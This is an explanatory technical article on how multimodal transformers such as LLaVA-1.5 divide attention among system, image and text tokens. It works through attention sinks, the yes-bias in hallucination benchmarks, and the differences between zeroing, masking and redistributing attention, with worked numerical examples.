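# Reweighting attention between image, text and system tokens in multimodal transformers

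## How a multimodal transformer divides its attention

A multimodal transformer is a language model that accepts pictures as well as text. It works on a sequence of tokens and keeps a vector of numbers for each. A text token is a piece of a word, and an image token is a small square patch of the picture. In the attention step, the model computes weights for each token over that token and the ones before it, then takes a weighted average of the information those tokens hold. The weights sum to one, so more attention to one part of the prompt leaves less for the rest.

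Researchers usually sort the prompt into three token groups. The system tokens are everything before the image, including the start token and a standing instruction to the assistant. The image tokens represent patches of the image. The text tokens are the user's question and, in longer outputs, the words generated so far. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) used this division in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, and concluded that a habit of answering "yes" comes from the attention that system tokens receive. Their main test model was LLaVA-1.5 7B, a 2023 model with about seven billion parameters. It is old and weak by 2026 standards, but anyone can download it and edit its attention, and much of the research on this subject uses it.

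### From a picture and a question to one word

Suppose the picture shows a person, a chair and a dining table, and the question is "Is there a couch in the image?" The correct answer is "no".

The picture first goes through an image encoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA-1.5 on an existing encoder, CLIP-ViT-L-336px. This encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into patches 14 pixels wide, giving a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. It is itself a transformer with 24 layers, and LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. Every patch can attend to every other patch within the encoder, as *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) notes, but not within the language model.

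The patch vectors are then mapped into the space in which the language model represents words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the original LLaVA, which multiplied them by a single trained matrix. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer neural network instead. This network outputs 576 vectors of the same length as word vectors, and the language model then processes them the same way it processes words.

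A template sets the order of the tokens in the prompt. The full LLaVA-1.5 template, which YaTharThShaRma999 added to the page of one release of the model in *Update README.md*, starts with a system message describing a chat between a curious user and an assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Then come a marker that opens the user's turn, the image, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The shorter template in Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation has no system message, so its system group consists of little more than the start token and the user marker. Two laboratories can therefore both report "system attention" in LLaVA-1.5 and mean groups of very different size, and anyone repeating an experiment needs the exact template. Because the assistant marker follows the question, it can be counted as text, which puts every position in one of the three groups.

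The assembled sequence enters Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. Each of the model's 32 layers first runs attention, which moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position of the prompt into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues trained the model on short-answer questions that end with a request for a single word or phrase, so for the couch question nearly all the probability should fall on "Yes" and "No".

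Yes/no questions are convenient for experiments on attention because each answer depends entirely on one vector at one position, and a researcher can score the answer without a human judge or a second model.

### One attention head

Each layer of LLaVA-1.5 7B runs 32 attention heads side by side, every one with its own trained matrices. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying $x_i$ by one of these matrices. The query at position $i$ meets the key at position $j$ in a score:

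$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} \;\text{ if } j \le i, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \;\text{ if } j > i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, and the weights determine the head's output:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights at each position $i$ are positive and sum to one. Keys and queries determine how much position $i$ takes from the value vector at position $j$.

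The attention mass of a token group $G$ is the sum of the weights that fall on it, $A_G(i) = \sum_{j \in G} a_{ij}$. The three masses sum to one, and the head's output splits in the same way:

$$o_i = A_{\text{sys}}\,\bar v_{\text{sys}} + A_{\text{img}}\,\bar v_{\text{img}} + A_{\text{txt}}\,\bar v_{\text{txt}}$$

where $\bar v_G$ is the average of the group's value vectors, with the attention weights as the weights of the average. A group's contribution is therefore a product of two things, and a map of attention weights contains only one of them. Take a head that gives masses of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15 to system, image and text, and suppose that $\bar v$ has length 0.1 for the system group and length 1 for the other two. The contributions then have lengths 0.075, 0.10 and 0.15. The group with three quarters of the attention contributes the least.

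Published percentages of attention mass are averages, and they are hard to compare because researchers average over different things. Chan and colleagues aggregate the weights over heads and query positions within a chosen set of layers. Others consider only the question tokens or only the answer tokens. A figure of 70% from one paper and 85% from another may therefore describe the same behavior in the same model.

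### What the causal mask fixes in advance

The scores of minus infinity in the formula form the causal mask, which gives every later position a weight of exactly zero. A language model needs the mask because it learns by predicting the next token, which would be trivial if that token were visible.

The mask lets each system token attend only to itself and to earlier system tokens. In the first layer, the vectors at these positions are just the token embeddings, so the layer's output there depends only on the system prompt. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to layer 32. For a given system prompt, the keys and values of the system tokens in every layer are therefore identical for every picture and question, and cannot carry information about the image. Software that serves language models relies on this when it computes the keys and values of a shared opening once and reuses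 them across requests.

System tokens hold no information about the picture, but the attention that later tokens give them can still depend on it, because the query at the final position and the keys that compete with the system keys in the softmax depend on the picture and the question. The system tokens' contribution to a head's output is always a sum of the same fixed value vectors, with weights that depend on the input. If one system token receives nearly all of the group's attention, the contribution has a fixed direction and only its length changes. An experiment that removes this attention may therefore subtract different vectors for different prompts.

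The argument assumes that the system prompt is constant and that the image follows it. Newer models mostly keep this order. *RI-Prune* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision as taking the system prompt first, then images, then the question. But if a user types the question before inserting the picture, the group "everything before the image" includes the question and is no longer constant. Changes to the attention mask could also break the argument. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, since patches have no natural order in time. This change applies only between image tokens, so the system tokens still cannot attend to the image.

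Image tokens likewise precede the question, so their vectors depend on the picture and the system prompt but not on what the user asks. Information can flow from image tokens to question tokens and generated tokens but, as *What's in the Image?* (2024) points out, not in the other direction. In the couch example, the model therefore has to search for a couch at text positions.

### Attention sinks

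In LLaVA-1.5, neither the question tokens nor the answer tokens direct most of their attention to the image. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) reported that the system prompt receives 85% of the attention from output tokens in the 30 deeper layers. Per token, the system prompt received 472 times as much attention as the image. The division was more balanced only in the first two layers. Chan and colleagues, summarising several measurements, put the usual share for system tokens at over 70%.

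Most of this attention goes to a few attention sinks, tokens that draw much attention whatever the input and tend to mean very little. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists the start token, full stops and line breaks as typical sinks. *SAGE* (2026) attributes their position at the front of the prompt to the fact that the weights must sum to one and every later position can see the earliest tokens. When no token in the prompt matches a head's query well, the weight still has to go somewhere. If it goes to a token with a very small value vector, the head adds almost nothing at that position, which may be the best available result.

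Two further properties help to recognise a sink. First, its vector has extreme values in a few fixed coordinates. Kang and colleagues used coordinates 1415 and 2533 for Llama 2, and so for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Second, its key gets a high score from almost any query. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the key directly in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, using four models and 20 images. They replaced the keys of eight randomly chosen image tokens with the key of the main text sink, the non-image token that receives the most attention from the question. The eight tokens then received 91% to 97% of all attention within the image. This is good evidence that, in these models, the direction of the key is enough to create a sink.

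The experiment also shows that image tokens can become sinks, and some do so without intervention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats sinks as normal in multimodal models, both at early text tokens, where they are inherited from the language model, and at certain image tokens. When Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens in LLaVA-1.5 from reading the image sinks, performance barely changed, but it dropped markedly when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens. A head can therefore have a large image mass and still take little information from the image.

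The text sink forms after the first layer. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) examined an audio-visual model and found a single token with an unusually large vector in the system-prompt region at layer 15, and still at layer 30, but not at the input. Zhang and colleagues found that the text sink receives more attention than any other text position from about a third of the way through the network onwards.

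Recent models also have sinks. Zhang and colleagues measured ten from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4 families. In the seven models where every layer can attend to the whole prompt, the text sink alone receives between 49% and 77% of the question's attention. This sink is the first token in most of the seven, but in InternVL3-8B it is a line break in the system prompt. These percentages are for a single token, whereas the 70% and 85% for LLaVA-1.5 are for a whole group of tokens.

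In Gemma-4, by contrast, the text sink takes only 0.10 to 0.22 of the attention, and only in the seven or eight layers that can reach it. The other layers use a sliding window, which limits attention to a stretch of recent tokens, and a large image puts the start of the prompt outside the question's window. In these layers, image tokens receive more than half of the question's attention, and a few of them act as sinks with value vectors of ordinary size. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window, the share of the question's attention going to the text before the image rose from zero to between 0.37 and 0.49 in these layers. Shrinking the image also made it coarser, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of distance, but the result fits the idea that the image sinks were substitutes for a text sink out of reach. Findings about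 system tokens in LLaVA-1.5 may therefore not carry over to models of this design.

Deleting the attention to a text sink removes a substantial part of what the head adds, even though that part contains no information about the image. Sinks are commonly described as inert because their value vectors are near zero, but a text sink also has a very large weight. In the full-attention models that have strong image sinks, Zhang and colleagues found that the value vectors of those sinks are less than a tenth as long as the typical image token's, and about as long as the text sink's. Yet at the layer where the image sinks are strongest, the text sink's contribution was 0.38 to 0.66 times as long as the head's entire output. This ratio is probably so high because the remaining weight is spread over many tokens whose value vectors point in different directions and partly cancel, which leaves the whole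 output short as well.

### Hallucination, the yes-bias and the test sets

A multimodal model hallucinates when its output includes a claim that the image does not support. In object hallucination, the model names or confirms an object that is not in the image. This can happen in both long descriptions and one-word answers.

The yes-bias is the tendency to answer "yes" to yes/no questions more often than is correct. If a model says there is a couch in a dining room that has none, that is an object hallucination, but it takes a set of questions to tell whether the model misread a chair or would have said "yes" to anything. The simplest measure compares the yes-rate, the share of answers that are "yes", with the share that should be. On the HallusionBench test set, the correct answer is "yes" for 42% of the questions, but Chan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 7B says "yes" to 90%.

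Before anyone looked at system attention, Liu and colleagues attributed this habit in the original LLaVA to a lack of yes/no questions in the training data. Adding a set of short-answer questions about images raised that model's score on MME, another yes/no test, from 809.6 to 1197.0, and a clear instruction about the answer format raised it further, to 1323.8. Better training data evidently helps with such questions, although an MME score reflects knowledge and perception as well as bias. This explanation is compatible with one based on attention, because training produces the attention pattern.

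Seven test sets recur in this research. The shares of correct "yes" answers are those that Chan and colleagues give for their versions.

| Test set | What the model has to judge | Correct answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | Whether a named object is in the picture | 50% |
| BEAF | Whether an object is present, with some pictures edited to remove objects | 34% |
| HallusionBench | Mixed questions, including optical illusions, text in images and reasoning | 42% |
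| MME | Mixed questions, many on recognising artworks, landmarks, films and scenes | 50% |
| NaturalBench | The same statement against two slightly different pictures | 50% |
| SugarCrepe | Two slightly different captions against the same picture | 50% |
| Winoground | Captions with the same words in a different order, against pictures | 50% |

POPE has three parts, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random part uses any absent object, the popular part uses ones that are frequent in the dataset, and the adversarial part uses ones that would suit the scene. For the dining-room picture, an airplane is a random choice, a car a popular one and a couch an adversarial one. The couch is the hardest, since a general impression of a furnished room suggests the answer "yes".

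The other six sets consist of pairs of nearly identical prompts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". This permits a stricter score called paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gets both answers right. A model that always says "yes" has an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a paired accuracy of zero, while random guessing gives 50% and 25%. LLaVA-1.5 7B gets 53% and 7% on Winoground, so its paired accuracy is below chance.

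## Removing attention and renormalising it are different operations

A researcher who wants to know what the system tokens contribute to an answer can remove the attention they receive in two ways. The researcher can set their attention weights to zero and leave the other weights alone, or mask the system tokens before the softmax, which then divides all of the attention between image and text. Both methods remove the system tokens' contribution from a head's output, but masking also enlarges the contributions that remain, often several times over. Papers use words like "ablating", "blocking" and "zeroing out" for both.

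### Three ways to remove a token group

Take a head with masses of 0.80 for system, 0.05 for image and 0.15 for text, and shorten the value vectors to two numbers to keep the arithmetic small. Let the averages be (0.1, 0.1) for system, (4, 0) for image and (0, 2) for text. The system group then looks like an attention sink. The output, the sum of each group's mass times its average value vector, is

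$$o = 0.80\,(0.1, 0.1) + 0.05\,(4, 0) + 0.15\,(0, 2) = (0.28, 0.38)$$

Zeroing after softmax sets the weights of the removed group $S$ to zero, which subtracts the group's contribution:

$$o_{\text{zero}} = o - A_S\,\bar v_S = (0.20, 0.30)$$

The remaining weights now sum to 0.20 instead of one.

Masking before softmax, or knockout, sets the group's scores to minus infinity, just as the causal mask does for later positions. The exponentials of those scores become zero and drop out of the softmax denominator. Since $A_S$ was the group's share of the denominator, the new denominator is $1 - A_S$ times the old one, and every surviving weight grows by the same factor:

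$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - A_S}, \qquad o_{\text{mask}} = \frac{o - A_S\,\bar v_S}{1 - A_S} = \frac{(0.20, 0.30)}{0.20} = (1.0, 1.5)$$

Value zeroing keeps all the attention weights unchanged and replaces the group's value vectors with zeros. Mohebbi and colleagues proposed it in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) to measure how much one token draws on another. They zero one token's value vector in every head of a layer, recompute the layer's output at another position, and use the cosine distance between the old and new outputs as the score. They chose this over deleting the token's whole vector because deletion also changes its key and query, which shifts the attention pattern, so the two outputs would come from different patterns.

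The test used sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne" with the verb hidden, so that the word "pictures" decides between "do" and "does". In the language model BERT, raw attention weights were worse than random scores at picking out the deciding word. Accounting for the length of the value vectors helped a great deal, and value zeroing did best. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later applied value zeroing to models that generate text from left to right, the type used in LLaVA.

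For a head's output, value zeroing and zeroing after softmax are the same operation, because a zero weight times a vector equals a weight times a zero vector:

| Operation | System weight | Image weight | Text weight | Output | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | (0.28, 0.38) | 0.47 |
| Zeroing after softmax | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | (0.20, 0.30) | 0.36 |
| Value zeroing | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | (0.20, 0.30) | 0.36 |
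| Masking before softmax | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | (1.0, 1.5) | 1.80 |

In practice, value zeroing is harder to confine to one query position, such as the final one, because every position that attends to a token uses the same value vector, whereas each attention weight belongs to one query position in one head. Some newer models also share value vectors between several heads. However, fast attention software often doesn't store the weights, which makes value zeroing the easier way to get the effect of zeroing them after softmax. All three operations can also change the weights in later layers, because those layers compute their queries and keys from the edited output.

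### The gain from renormalising

Write $\hat o$ for the output after masking. It is the average of the value vectors outside the removed group, weighted by attention. The original output is then

$$o = A_S\,\bar v_S + (1 - A_S)\,\hat o$$

Zeroing and masking both delete the first term, but masking also removes the factor $1 - A_S$ from the second. In the example, $\hat o$ is (1.0, 1.5), and the unedited head adds only a fifth of it.

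The gain of an intervention is the factor by which it multiplies a group's contribution to the head's output. Zeroing has a gain of 0 for the removed group and 1 for the others. Masking also has a gain of 0 for the removed group, but for the others the gain is $1/(1 - A_S)$:

| Attention mass of the removed group | Gain for the remaining groups |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
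| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The gain rises steeply as the system mass approaches 1, so the average mass across heads is a poor guide to it. Two heads with system masses of 0.50 and 0.99 have an average of about 0.75, which would give a gain of about 4, but their actual gains are 2 and 100. However large the gain, the output is an average of the remaining value vectors, so it is never longer than the longest of them.

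Within one head, the outputs after zeroing and after masking point in the same direction, since one is a positive multiple of the other. The ratio of image to text attention is also the same. In the example, masking raises the image mass from 0.05 to 0.25, but it also raises the text mass from 0.15 to 0.75, so text still has three times as much.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, warn that the image's share of attention can rise merely because competition in the softmax has weakened. Their method splits a head's output into a part from the image and a part from all other tokens, and multiplies each part by its own gate after the softmax, without renormalising. With a gate of 0.5 on everything except the image, the example head's output becomes (0.20, 0) + 0.5 × (0.08, 0.38) = (0.24, 0.19). The image contribution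 keeps its original size, and the output's direction moves closer to it.

Across heads, zeroing and masking can lead in different directions. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, after multiplying each by a trained matrix, and masking enlarges some heads more than others. Suppose a second head in the same layer has a system mass of only 0.20, and that (0.8, 0) remains of its output after zeroing. Ignore the trained matrices. Zeroing in both heads gives the layer

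$$(0.20, 0.30) + (0.8, 0) = (1.0, 0.3)$$

Masking multiplies the first head's remainder by 5 and the second's by 1.25:

$$(1.0, 1.5) + (1.0, 0) = (2.0, 1.5)$$

The first sum lies 17 degrees from the horizontal axis and the second 37 degrees. Each head kept its direction, but the one with a large attention mass on system tokens contributes much more to the second sum.

The length of a head's output matters even when a researcher edits only that head, because the layer adds the output to the vector already at that position. If that vector is (3, 0), adding (0.20, 0.30) turns it by about 5 degrees and adding (1.0, 1.5) turns it by about 21. The cosine distance between these two head outputs would be zero, because they differ only in length. Mohebbi and colleagues compare the outputs of the whole layer, so their score would reflect the difference between the two operations.

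### Proportional redistribution is masking, if done head by head

Chan and colleagues describe their main intervention as two steps. They set the attention mass of a source group to zero, then give that mass to the other two groups in proportion to what those already have. For a recipient group $r$ the new mass is

$$A'_r = A_r + A_S\,\frac{A_r}{1 - A_S} = \frac{A_r}{1 - A_S}$$

This is the masking formula. If the tokens within each group also keep their relative weights, proportional redistribution and knockout give identical outputs, so an experimenter can use whichever is easier to program. The equivalence holds only for proportional redistribution. A pairwise transfer gives all the removed mass to one of the two remaining groups, which changes the balance between them.

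It also holds only if the calculation runs separately for every head and query position. Chan and colleagues write their equations with masses aggregated over heads and positions, which, taken literally, gives a different operation. Suppose two heads have system masses of 0.90 and 0.10. If each head is renormalised separately, the remaining weights grow by factors of 10 and about 1.1. The average system mass is 0.50, so a common factor would be 2, and the weights would sum to 0.20 in the first head and 1.80 in the second. Anyone repeating the experiment should check that the edited weights sum to one at each position in each head. After zeroing without renormalising, they should sum to $1 - A_S$.

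An experimenter can also redistribute only a fraction $t$ of the group's mass, in which case the gain for the recipients is $1 + tA_S/(1 - A_S)$. In the example head, moving just 30% of the system attention multiplies the contributions of image and text by 2.2.

Chan and colleagues say they redistribute attention, rather than rescale a group's weights without renormalising, for numerical stability. But the choice also affects the model's answers. In their tests on LLaVA-1.5 7B, removing late-layer system attention hardly changed the yes-rate on most test sets, while redistributing it lowered the rate considerably. Both operations delete the same thing within each head, so the difference must come from the gain that redistribution applies to other tokens' weights.

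### Where the operations come from

Both operations are older than multimodal language models. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights show which parts of a text matter to models that sort questions by topic or predict the ratings of reviews. They erased items by setting their weights to zero and renormalising the rest. Erasing the item with the highest weight usually did not change the model's decision. They also compared how many items they had to erase to change the decision when they followed the order of the attention weights and when they followed the order of a gradient, which estimates how sensitive the decision is to each weight. For ten of their 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order required fewer erasures in more than half of the test cases.

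Serrano and Smith renormalised because the output would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. This made sense for their classifiers, in which the attention layer's output went straight to the final decision. The reason is weaker in a transformer with attention sinks, where heads often add almost nothing and the large output after renormalising may be the one that never occurred in training.

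Knockout in language models goes back to Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", for which the model correctly predicted the next word. They then stopped the last position from attending to the subject, here "Beats Music", in a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the correct word by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied the method to LLaVA models, blocking connections between the image, the question and the last position.

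Geva and colleagues describe knockout as "zeroing-out" connections, but their formula sets the mask to minus infinity before the softmax, so the other weights grow. A fall in probability after knockout may therefore come from the missing information, the amplification of everything else, or both. This amplification is negligible when the blocked tokens hold little attention, but large when they include an attention sink. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject includes the first token, which is the usual sink in GPT-2, so blocking the subject may also block the sink. The order of the two effects stayed the same when Geva and colleagues varied the subject's position in the sentence, which suggests that the sink does not explain it.

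### What sinks do, and whether their attention is redundant

In the example head, zeroing the system group moves the output by 0.11, and masking it moves the output by 1.33, about twelve times as far. Deleting a sink without renormalising usually changes the output little because the sink's value vector is small, although its large weight can partly offset this.

The contribution that zeroing removes also tends to be the same for every token. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, an earlier paper, *KVSink*, compared the direction of the sinks' contribution across all tokens of a text and found it highly consistent in every head with sinks. The sink therefore acts much like a bias, a constant that the head adds whatever the input. Another paper in the survey, *Systematic Outliers*, concluded that these outliers in attention work as scaling factors that depend on the context.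 This fits the formula $o = A_S\,\bar v_S + (1 - A_S)\,\hat o$, where the sink's mass $A_S$ sets the factor $1 - A_S$ that scales what the head gathers from other tokens. Zeroing keeps this factor, while masking sets it to one in every head.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere. If the start token is masked at a position that does not follow an apostrophe, the remaining weights are scaled up to sum to one, and the head adds a full-sized average of tokens that did not match its query. The weights are scaled up more when the start token held more of the attention,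 so masking amplifies the most inactive heads the most.

In one of the two main accounts of why models develop sinks, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*) explain them as a store for attention that a head does not need. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. By this measure, 92% of the heads in Llama 2 7B have a sink, and 93% in its chat version, so the sinks were there before chat training. The figure is still 90% when the input is random tokens. It falls to zero when the input is one token repeated, because all positions then have identical vectors and share the attention.

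Gu and colleagues also trained small models. When they gave each head an extra trainable key with no content to read, the sink moved from the first token to that key. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately and does not force the weights to sum to one, no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. This is good evidence that normalisation is a large part of the cause. Removal is ambiguous under softmax but not when weights are computed separately, because masking one token then leaves the other weights unchanged, and knockout and zeroing are the same operation.

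Barbero and colleagues accept this picture of inactive heads and argue that they protect the model from over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the vectors at different positions become too similar to be useful. Attention to a sink adds nothing to this mixing. If 0.8 of each position's attention goes to the sink, the paths that run through attention to other tokens in three successive layers have a combined weight of 0.2³, or 0.008. Masking the sink in all three layers raises that to one. The real effect is smaller, because each layer also passes on the existing vector unchanged.

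To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. The change affected other positions much more when they removed the start token, which also made the attention patterns smoother. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, and they found strong sinks in 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in that family. The removal experiment is not conclusive, because a model trained with a start token may behave oddly without one for other reasons.

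How sinks form also differs between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink in GPT-2 to three interacting components. Disrupting any one of them weakened the sink, removed it or moved it to another token. But other models have sinks even though they lack some of these components, so findings about how sinks form may not transfer between models. It seems wise to be equally cautious about findings on what sinks do.

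Chan and colleagues call a group's attention functionally redundant if ablating it does not reduce performance. When the ablation is zeroing without renormalising, this tests whether the model needs the content of the system tokens, the term $A_S\,\bar v_S$, but not whether it needs the factor $1 - A_S$, which zeroing leaves in place. Attention to a sink could therefore easily count as redundant even if it usefully keeps a head's output small. The system-mediated hypothesis, that surplus attention on system tokens deprives the image and text of attention, also requires that some heads' outputs are smaller than they should be. Only an intervention with a gain above one can test that.

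Chan and colleagues suggest that attention to sinks encourages the model to mix image and text into coarse summaries, and they cite Barbero and colleagues as support. But Barbero and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that sinks slow mixing. If so, moving attention from sinks to image and text should increase mixing. Chan and colleagues did find that image and text vectors were less alike after redistribution. This supports their suggestion, but it is a new finding that the theory of over-mixing does not support.

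### When there is nothing to renormalise

Masking and redistribution fail at any position that can attend only to the removed group. When system attention is the target, this includes every system token because of the causal mask. Each system token's attention to the system group sums to exactly one, so the formula divides by zero. Serrano and Smith had the same problem when they removed inputs one after another until none were left, and they replaced the output with a zero vector. For system attention, the simplest solution is to edit only the positions after the system tokens.

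The failure can go unnoticed. If every score in a row is minus infinity, the softmax produces an error value that spreads through the model, and the experimenter notices. But some software uses a very large negative number instead. All the scores in the row then round to the same number, and the softmax gives equal weight to every position, possibly including later ones that the causal mask should hide. Information about the picture could then reach the system tokens.

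The first image token is a milder case. It can attend only to the system tokens and itself, so once those are masked, all its attention goes to itself. The next few image tokens can attend only to themselves and the few image tokens before them. Editing attention only at the question tokens or the final position avoids this.

When the removed mass $A_S$ is close to one, rounding can make $1 - A_S$ zero even though some attention remains. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 0.999 rounds to 1. Summing the remaining weights directly is safer than subtracting from one, and masking before the softmax avoids the subtraction.

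### Subtracting a constant from every score

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, present a method called Fox that reduces hallucination by suppressing selected heads while the model generates text. It picks heads that combine a large system mass with attention spread widely over the image. It then applies what the paper calls numerical logit saturation, which subtracts a large constant $\gamma$ from the head's attention scores before the softmax. As the formula stands, the constant is the same for every score in the head, and it cancels:

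$$\frac{e^{s_{ij} - \gamma}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im} - \gamma}} = \frac{e^{-\gamma}\,e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{-\gamma}\sum_m e^{s_{im}}} = a_{ij}$$

In exact arithmetic, this step does nothing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the effect to limited numerical precision. Suppose $\gamma$ is 10,000 and the software uses 16-bit floats (float16), in which neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart. Scores of 1 and 3 become −9,999 and −9,997, and both round to −10,000. The second token had about seven times the weight of the first, and now the two are equal. Scores of 3 and 6 become −9,997 and −9,994, which round to −10,000 and −9,992, so the ratio of the weights rises from about 20 to nearly 3,000. Rounding can therefore flatten or sharpen attention, depending on the scores. In 32-bit precision, neighbouring numbers near 10,000 are only about 0.001 apart, so the same code would change almost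 nothing.

To lower the attention on system tokens by design, an experimenter has to subtract the constant from their scores alone. Subtracting $c$ from the scores of group $S$ gives the other groups a gain of

$$\frac{1}{1 - A_S\,(1 - e^{-c})}$$

In the example head, $c = 1$ lowers the system mass from 0.80 to 0.60 and doubles the contributions of image and text. With $c = 5$, the system mass falls to 0.03 and the contributions grow by a factor of 4.9, close to the factor of 5 under full masking. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues describe their intervention as pushing unreliable connections to near-zero probability and renormalising the remaining attention, which fits this version better than it fits their formula. A replication should therefore start from their code and record both the constant and the number format.

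In Fox's tests, the edit worked better on the selected heads than on randomly chosen ones, so it has some effect. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the edit, because Fox runs the model with and without it and adds the two sets of next-word scores, doubling the edited set when the two runs largely agree. If the edit did nothing, the sum would be three times the original scores. Tripling the scores makes random sampling much less random, which could raise accuracy by itself.

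On the adversarial part of POPE, Fox raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 76.77% with ordinary sampling to 81.93%. Chan and colleagues measured 82.23% for the unedited 7B model in their own set-up. Yu and colleagues also report that Fox beats two rival methods when the model always picks the most probable word. Isolating the effect of the attention edit requires comparing Fox with the unedited model under that same rule.

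## Moving attention from one group to another

Masking a group of tokens redistributes its attention among the remaining tokens in proportion to the attention they already have. Most methods for reducing hallucination instead move attention to a specific group, usually the image tokens. They differ in which tokens lose attention, how much is moved, and how the receiving tokens share it. Two methods that both "increase image attention" can therefore change a head's output by very different amounts.

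### Pairwise transfers

Besides proportional redistribution, Chan and colleagues used pairwise transfers, which move all of one group's attention mass to a single other group. For a source group $S$, a recipient $R$ and a transferred fraction $t$, the new masses are

$$A'_S = (1 - t)\,A_S, \qquad A'_R = A_R + t A_S$$

The third group keeps its mass. These equations leave open how the recipient's tokens share what they receive. If they share it in proportion to their existing weights, the group's average value vector stays the same and its contribution grows by a gain of

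$$g_R = 1 + t\,\frac{A_S}{A_R}$$

Proportional redistribution gives both recipients a gain of $1 + tA_S/(1 - A_S)$. In a pairwise transfer, the denominator is the recipient's own mass, so the gain is largest for a group that started with little attention. The table shows full transfers for the example head from the previous section, with masses of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 and the same value vectors.

| Edit | System mass | Image mass | Text mass | Image gain | Text gain | Output |
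|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | (0.28, 0.38) |
| System to image | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 17 | 1 | (3.40, 0.30) |
| System to text | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 6.3 | (0.20, 1.90) |
| Text to image | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 4 | 0 | (0.88, 0.08) |
| System, proportional | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 5 | 5 | (1.00, 1.50) |
| Text, proportional | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 | (0.33, 0.09) |

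The edit in the last row mainly boosts the system tokens, though it could be mistaken for one that boosts the image. It removes 0.15 from the text, and 0.141 of that goes to the system tokens because they already hold most of the attention. The image gets the remaining 0.009.

### Equal transfers are unequal doses

Every edit in the table moves all of a group's attention, yet the image gain in the four edits that add to the image ranges from 1.18 to 17. According to Chan and colleagues, if hallucination comes mainly from too little image attention, proportional redistribution should help about equally whether the attention comes from the system tokens or the text, since both edits increase image attention. In the example head, however, taking attention from the system tokens increases image attention fivefold, while taking it from the text increases it by 18%. If the system-token edit worked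 better, the reason could be the size of the increase rather than its source.

When Chan and colleagues edited every head in the model at once, they moved only 10%, 20% or 30% of a group's attention, because larger transfers tended to make the model collapse. Even when the percentage is the same, the effect depends on which group the attention comes from. In the example head, moving 30% of the system group's attention to the image multiplies the image's contribution by 5.8, compared with 1.9 for 30% of the text group's attention.

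A dose-matched comparison of two sources would fix the recipient's gain and choose the fraction to suit:

$$t = (g_R - 1)\,\frac{A_R}{A_S}$$

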